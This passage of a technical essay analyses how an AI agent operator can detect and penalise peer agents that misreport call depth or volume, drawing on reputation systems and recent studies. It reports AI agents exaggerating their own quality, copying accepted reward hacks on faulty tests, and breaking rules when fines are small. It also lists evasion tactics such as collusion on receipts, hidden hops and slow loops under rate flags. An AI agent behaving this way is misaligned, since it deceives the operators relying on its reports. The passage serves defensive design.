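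## Reputation and penalties for peers that misreport

Most peers have no attested gateway, so A still has to deal with unproven claims about depth and volume. It can check some of these claims against facts it already knows, and it can stop trading with peers that lie.

### Evidence that A can collect itself

Suppose A sends B a task with a return tag, and C sends the tag back in a request with a claimed depth of 1. A called B, not C, so the task has made at least three hops: A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any claim below 3 is false, but C may not be the peer that misreported. If B omitted the depth, C may have counted correctly from a wrong number. A signed hop chain would show whether C misreported, because B's entry would record the depth at which C received the task.

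Signed receipts can also contradict each other. If C signs a statement that it has made 12 calls for a task and later signs one giving the total as 9, the two statements prove to anyone that C misreported. But if B's receipt shows 12 calls and C's shows 9, A knows only that one of them is wrong.

A can also test C with B's help. A and B agree on an invented traveller whose name A has never used elsewhere. B then sends C a task at depth 5 that C can't finish without asking A about this traveller. C may not forward the task, so if a question about the traveller reaches A, C or an agent that C called has broken the limit, whatever depth the request claims. The tests have to look like ordinary work, or C will behave well only when it recognises one.

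C can misreport in many ways without A having anything that contradicts C's figures. For example, C can start a new chain without the tag, agree with D that neither will submit receipts for their calls, or hide hops among its own helpers.

### When honesty pays

Suppose C gains *G* from one lie, A catches the lie with probability *q*, and A then stops trading with C for good. Let *v* be what the trade is worth to C in each period. C values income one period from now at *d* times the same income today, where *d* is less than 1. The trade that C would lose is worth

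*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv*/(1 − *d*),

so honesty pays if

*q* × *dv*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *G*.

With *v* = 1, *d* = 0.9 and *G* = 2, the loss is 9 and *q* must be at least 0.22. The threshold is the same if C plans to lie in every period, because each lie brings the same gain and risk.

The condition fails if C can easily return under a new identity. Suppose C loses 1 by switching to a new identity, and A treats it like the old one. Then C loses at most 1 when A catches it, which is less than the gain of 2, so no value of *q* suffices. The condition also fails for lies that leave no trace, because *q* is then 0 and the size of the penalty makes no difference.

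Raising *q* can take a lot of work. If A relied only on test requests, its chance of catching a particular lie would equal the share of C's tasks that are tests. A *q* of 0.22 would require A and B to make up more than a fifth of C's tasks. But if each lie gained C only 0.1, a *q* of 0.011 would be enough, or about one test in every 90 tasks. Tests therefore work much better against frequent small lies than against a single large one.

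### Sharing experience through EigenTrust

C has more to lose if other companies also stop trading with it. If ten companies each offer C trade worth 9, the loss rises to 90 and the necessary *q* falls to 0.022. The companies need a way to combine their experiences of C, and the best-known method comes from file-sharing networks.

In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed giving each peer a single score based on everyone's experience with it:

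1. Each peer subtracts its bad dealings with another peer from its good ones, and treats a negative result as 0.
2. It divides each result by the sum of all its results, so that its ratings add up to 1.
3. It asks the peers it has rated for their own ratings, and weights each answer by its trust in the peer that gave it.
4. It repeats this with those peers' contacts, and so on, until the scores stop changing.

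Suppose A rates B at 0.8 and a car rental agent at 0.2. If B rates C at 0.5 and the car rental agent rates C at 0, A's trust in C after step 3 is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. After enough rounds, all peers arrive at the same scores.

A group of dishonest peers could rate only one another and hold on to any trust that reached them. EigenTrust prevents this by returning some trust in every round to a few peers that the designers trust from the start:

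new scores = (1 − *a*) × (scores from step 3) + *a* × (shares of the pre-trusted peers),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. Other peers calculate each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so no peer reports its own.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network in which 40% of the peers always sent fake files and praised one another. About 87% of downloads were fake when peers chose their sources at random, and about 10% when they used EigenTrust. Honest mistakes alone accounted for about 5%. In another simulation, dishonest peers did the most damage when they sent real files half the time, which made 28% of downloads fake. Dishonest peers could also divide the work, with some earning a good reputation and using it to recommend the others. Such a group had to supply about 400 real files to get 5,000 fake ones downloaded, compared with more than 1,000 when they didn't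 divide the work.

These results carry over only partly to interaction limits. Someone who downloads a fake song finds out by playing it, but A often can't tell that a depth was false, and it would count each undetected lie as a good dealing. EigenTrust can spread A's evidence to other companies but doesn't add to it.

### Cheap pseudonyms and false ratings

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how well reputation works when people can change their names freely. In their model, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two cheats earn nothing, and a cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see each name's history. After each period, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Players also occasionally cheat by mistake.

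Players who can't change their names can cooperate nearly all the time by refusing to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated. When players can change names at will, a cheater can return as a newcomer, so established players have to treat newcomers badly enough to deter this. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. It lowers the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each period. If 10% leave, the average payoff is about 0.95. They proved that in a large population where mistakes happen, no other equilibrium does substantially better.

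A's small quota for strangers is a form of dues. To remove C's incentive to misreport, C's combined loss from the dues and from obtaining a new identity must be at least *G*/*q*. With *G* = 2 and *q* = 0.5, that minimum is 4, and every honest newcomer bears the same loss.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich cheaters can exclude poorer honest players. They suggest that a trusted intermediary give each person one permanent pseudonym per community, signing it without seeing it. If the intermediary's identity checks prevent Sybil attacks, nobody could replace a pseudonym with a bad reputation, so honest newcomers could start with full trust.

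**False praise.** C can also create identities that praise one another. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) studies which scoring rules can resist this. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) summarises the finding that symmetric rules can't, but certain asymmetric rules can.

A symmetric reputation rule scores peers using only the pattern of ratings among them. A dishonest peer could use false identities to copy the whole network, ratings included, and the copy of the best-rated peer would get the same score as the original. An asymmetric rule starts from a chosen peer and measures how much trust reaches the others from there. The dishonest peer then gains little by copying the network, because trust can reach the copies only through the dishonest peer itself.

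One such rule, maximum flow, treats each rating as a pipe of limited capacity. If at most 30 units of trust can flow from A to C, none of C's false identities can score more than 30. But Stannat and colleagues note that the identities' combined score can still grow without limit. If A admitted one request for each point, 100 identities with 30 points each could send 3,000 requests. A should therefore make all the agents that C recommends share C's quota.

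Stannat and colleagues set out conditions under which an attacker who wants unlimited work from the network must also contribute unlimited work. Under these conditions, the attacker could still profit from false identities, but it could receive at most a fixed multiple of the work it contributed.

**False accusations.** C could falsely accuse B of lying, either to take B's customers or to retaliate after B reports C. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because users feared getting it in return. In EigenTrust, C can only withhold praise from B, because negative ratings count as 0. But this also weakens A's warnings about C, since a rating of 0 could also mean that A and C have never interacted. A better rule is to share only accusations that others can check, such as one backed by C's two contradictory signed totals.

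**Reputation from A's own dealings** avoids both false praise and false accusations. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* describes full personalisation as a necessary condition for a Sybil-proof reputation system. Kamvar and colleagues let each peer mix the shared score with its own experience in any proportion. If A gives the shared score no weight, neither C's friends nor its rivals can change C's standing with A. However, every company then has to catch C for itself, and C's loss falls from 90 back to 9.

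A peer can defeat both kinds of score by building a long good record before one large abuse, because the record is genuine. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't address a peer that sends a virus once in every 100 requests. The best defense is to limit what a good record allows a peer to do. If A catches a quarter of lies and trade with A is worth 9 to C, A shouldn't let C gain more than 2.25 from a single lie.

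### Self-reported quality in agent routing

Self-reported numbers can be worse than none if A rewards the peers that report the best ones. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) reports a simulation of a router that chose among ten agents with true quality scores between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven agents reported their scores almost exactly, while three exaggerated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45 and so claimed higher quality than the other seven.

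| How the router chose | Average quality over 100 simulated tasks | Average score over 10 tasks with real models (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| Highest self-reported quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| Highest attested quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

The router that believed the agents' own claims always chose one of the three that exaggerated. Prakash then varied the number of agents, the share of dishonest ones and the size of the exaggeration. Trusting the claims did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 configurations, mostly when at least 30% of the agents were dishonest and their exaggerations were medium or large. In the other 26, the claims were still useful.

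The test with real models used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku that was limited to one or two sentences per answer but claimed the highest quality. It is weaker evidence because it had only ten tasks and Sonnet both competed and judged the answers. Choosing by attested quality also did no better in this test than choosing at random. In the simulation, "attested" meant the true quality, so the 0.95 depended on perfect information, which a real attestation service may not be able to provide.

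The same danger applies to depth and volume. If A served requests with low claimed depths faster, it would favour peers that underreport. The remedy is less suited to these claims, because an agent's quality is fairly stable and a past measurement helps to predict its next answer, whereas depth changes with every request. The study didn't test false depths or volumes. Prakash's proposed protocol has a field for maximum delegation depth but doesn't enforce the limit, and agents can misreport how many tokens they used.

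The same protocol labels each quality score by who established it: the agent itself, the software that called it, a trusted issuer or an outside benchmark. A could label depth and volume figures similarly, and refuse to raise a quota based on a number that only the peer has reported.

### Turning scores into permissions

The Agent Trust Transport Protocol sets an agent's limits according to its record. Sharif (2026), in *ATTP*, gives each agent a score from 0 to 100. By default, five measures count equally: whether someone has verified the agent's code, how often its actions succeed, how consistent its behaviour is, how long it has operated, and how few anomalies it has caused. A service called the Trust Authority computes the score, and A could run its own. The draft's limits for payments are as follows:

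| Level | Score | Largest payment | Daily total | Minimum record at the level below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | None |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | 1 day and 5 successful actions |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 7 days and 20 successful actions |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 30 days and 100 successful actions |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 90 days and 500 successful actions |

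An agent gains half a point for each successful action and loses 2 points for exceeding a limit, 5 for an anomaly, and 15 for testing the limits with steadily larger actions. It needs at least 128 days and 625 successful actions to reach the top level, but it can lose a level immediately. Agents earn no points for dealing with others that have the same owner, and each owner's agents share an overall limit, which makes extra agents less useful.

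The waiting times make it slow to build up a good record for one large abuse, but the reward also grows, since the daily total rises fortyfold between L3 and L4. If C could keep $200,000 from one day's abuse and A had a one-in-four chance of catching it, honesty would be more profitable only if C's future trade were worth at least $800,000. However, the draft flags payments far above an agent's usual size, so C would have to raise its payments gradually.

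Other uses of the protocol can define equivalent limits, such as calls per minute. But none of the five measures covers depth, and C's loop could improve its score, because each answered question about travel dates would count as a successful action. The draft flags an agent that sends more than twice its previous maximum rate, so a slow loop would not be flagged. The June version was set to expire on 5 December 2026.

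Microsoft's toolkit uses a simpler threshold. In its A2A tutorial, an agent needs at least 300 points out of 1,000 to make any request. An agent with 500 points may run a search, but even one with 1,000 can't run system commands. Blocking the most dangerous actions at every score is a good safeguard against a peer that builds a long good record before committing one large abuse. Every agent that passes the threshold has the same rate limit, so a peer with 301 points gets 30 requests a minute, the same as one with 900. The threshold is useful only if A calculates the scores itself.

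### What tolerated violations teach other agents

Leniency towards C may affect how other agents behave. Vaid (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, November 2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass, and instructed them not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

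Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Timing also mattered. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, and 82% if the record already showed it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

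The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, but most used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The agents also saw working code that they could copy, and honest work could never pass, whereas A's peers normally can't see one another's requests and can usually do their jobs within the limits. Vaid's results are therefore good evidence that accepted violations can spread inside a shared workspace, but weaker evidence that they can spread between separate companies. They still give A a reason to refuse violations from the start, to tell other peers that it penalised C, and to leave out how C got around the limit.

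News of a penalty can also improve behaviour. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models choose suppliers for a company. A regulation covered the purchase, but the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the risk of a fine was low, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when it learned that another company had been fined, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in two models.

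A small penalty can reduce compliance if an agent treats it as the price of breaking a rule. When the prompt only required certified suppliers, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When Okamoto and colleagues added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell to 34%. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it returned to 100%. A should therefore state the depth limit as a rule and refuse requests that break it, rather than announce a small penalty for each extra hop.

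Strict operators may also lose some peers. *PAVE* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which language-model agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't. Agents tuned for reasoning systematically chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated.

### Graded penalties

A rarely knows at first whether a false number comes from a bug or a lie, so it should start with a penalty that an honest peer can survive. One possible scale is:

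| What A has found | What A does | What ends the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One false depth or total | Explains the error and cuts the quota from 30 requests a minute to 5 | A fix that passes a test |
| The same error after the operator has had time to fix it | Keeps the small quota and requires a larger deposit | A month without errors |
| Contradictory signed totals, or repeated failed tests | Suspends all the organisation's agents | The end of a fixed period, or a successful appeal |
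| Another serious violation after a suspension | Closes the account and deducts A's proven costs from the deposit | A successful appeal |

A temporary suspension can deter C. If it lasts *n* periods, C loses 9 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) in the earlier example. C gains 2 from each lie, and the shortest suspension that deters lying depends on how often A catches lies.

| Share of lies that A catches | Loss needed | Shortest suspension |
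|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3 periods |
| 50% | 4 | 6 periods |
| 25% | 8 | 21 periods |
| 20% | 10 | None is long enough |

These figures assume that C can't return under another name. If a new identity costs less than the suspension, C will buy one.

For an appeal, A should give the operator the disputed request, its time and the evidence against it, so that an honest operator can compare them with its own logs. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the case. A may have to withhold which requests were tests, because C could use this to recognise the next one. Sharif's draft freezes a suspended agent's score instead of resetting it, so an agent that wins its appeal doesn't start again from zero.

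A can't excuse every bug. Friedman and Resnick point out that if players don't punish mistakes, others will cheat and claim it was a mistake. But punishing mistakes harshly also weakens the reason to be honest. Suppose that in each period A has a 5% chance of permanently cutting off an honest peer by mistake. The future trade a peer can lose by lying is then worth 6.2 instead of 9, because an honest peer may lose it too. A would have to catch at least 37% of lies, up from 22%, to make honesty the better choice.

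Suspending B also hurts A. If B's software miscounts after an update and A suspends B for six periods, A's customers can't book hotels through B during that time. With the smaller quota instead, B could still take five bookings a minute while its developers fix the bug.
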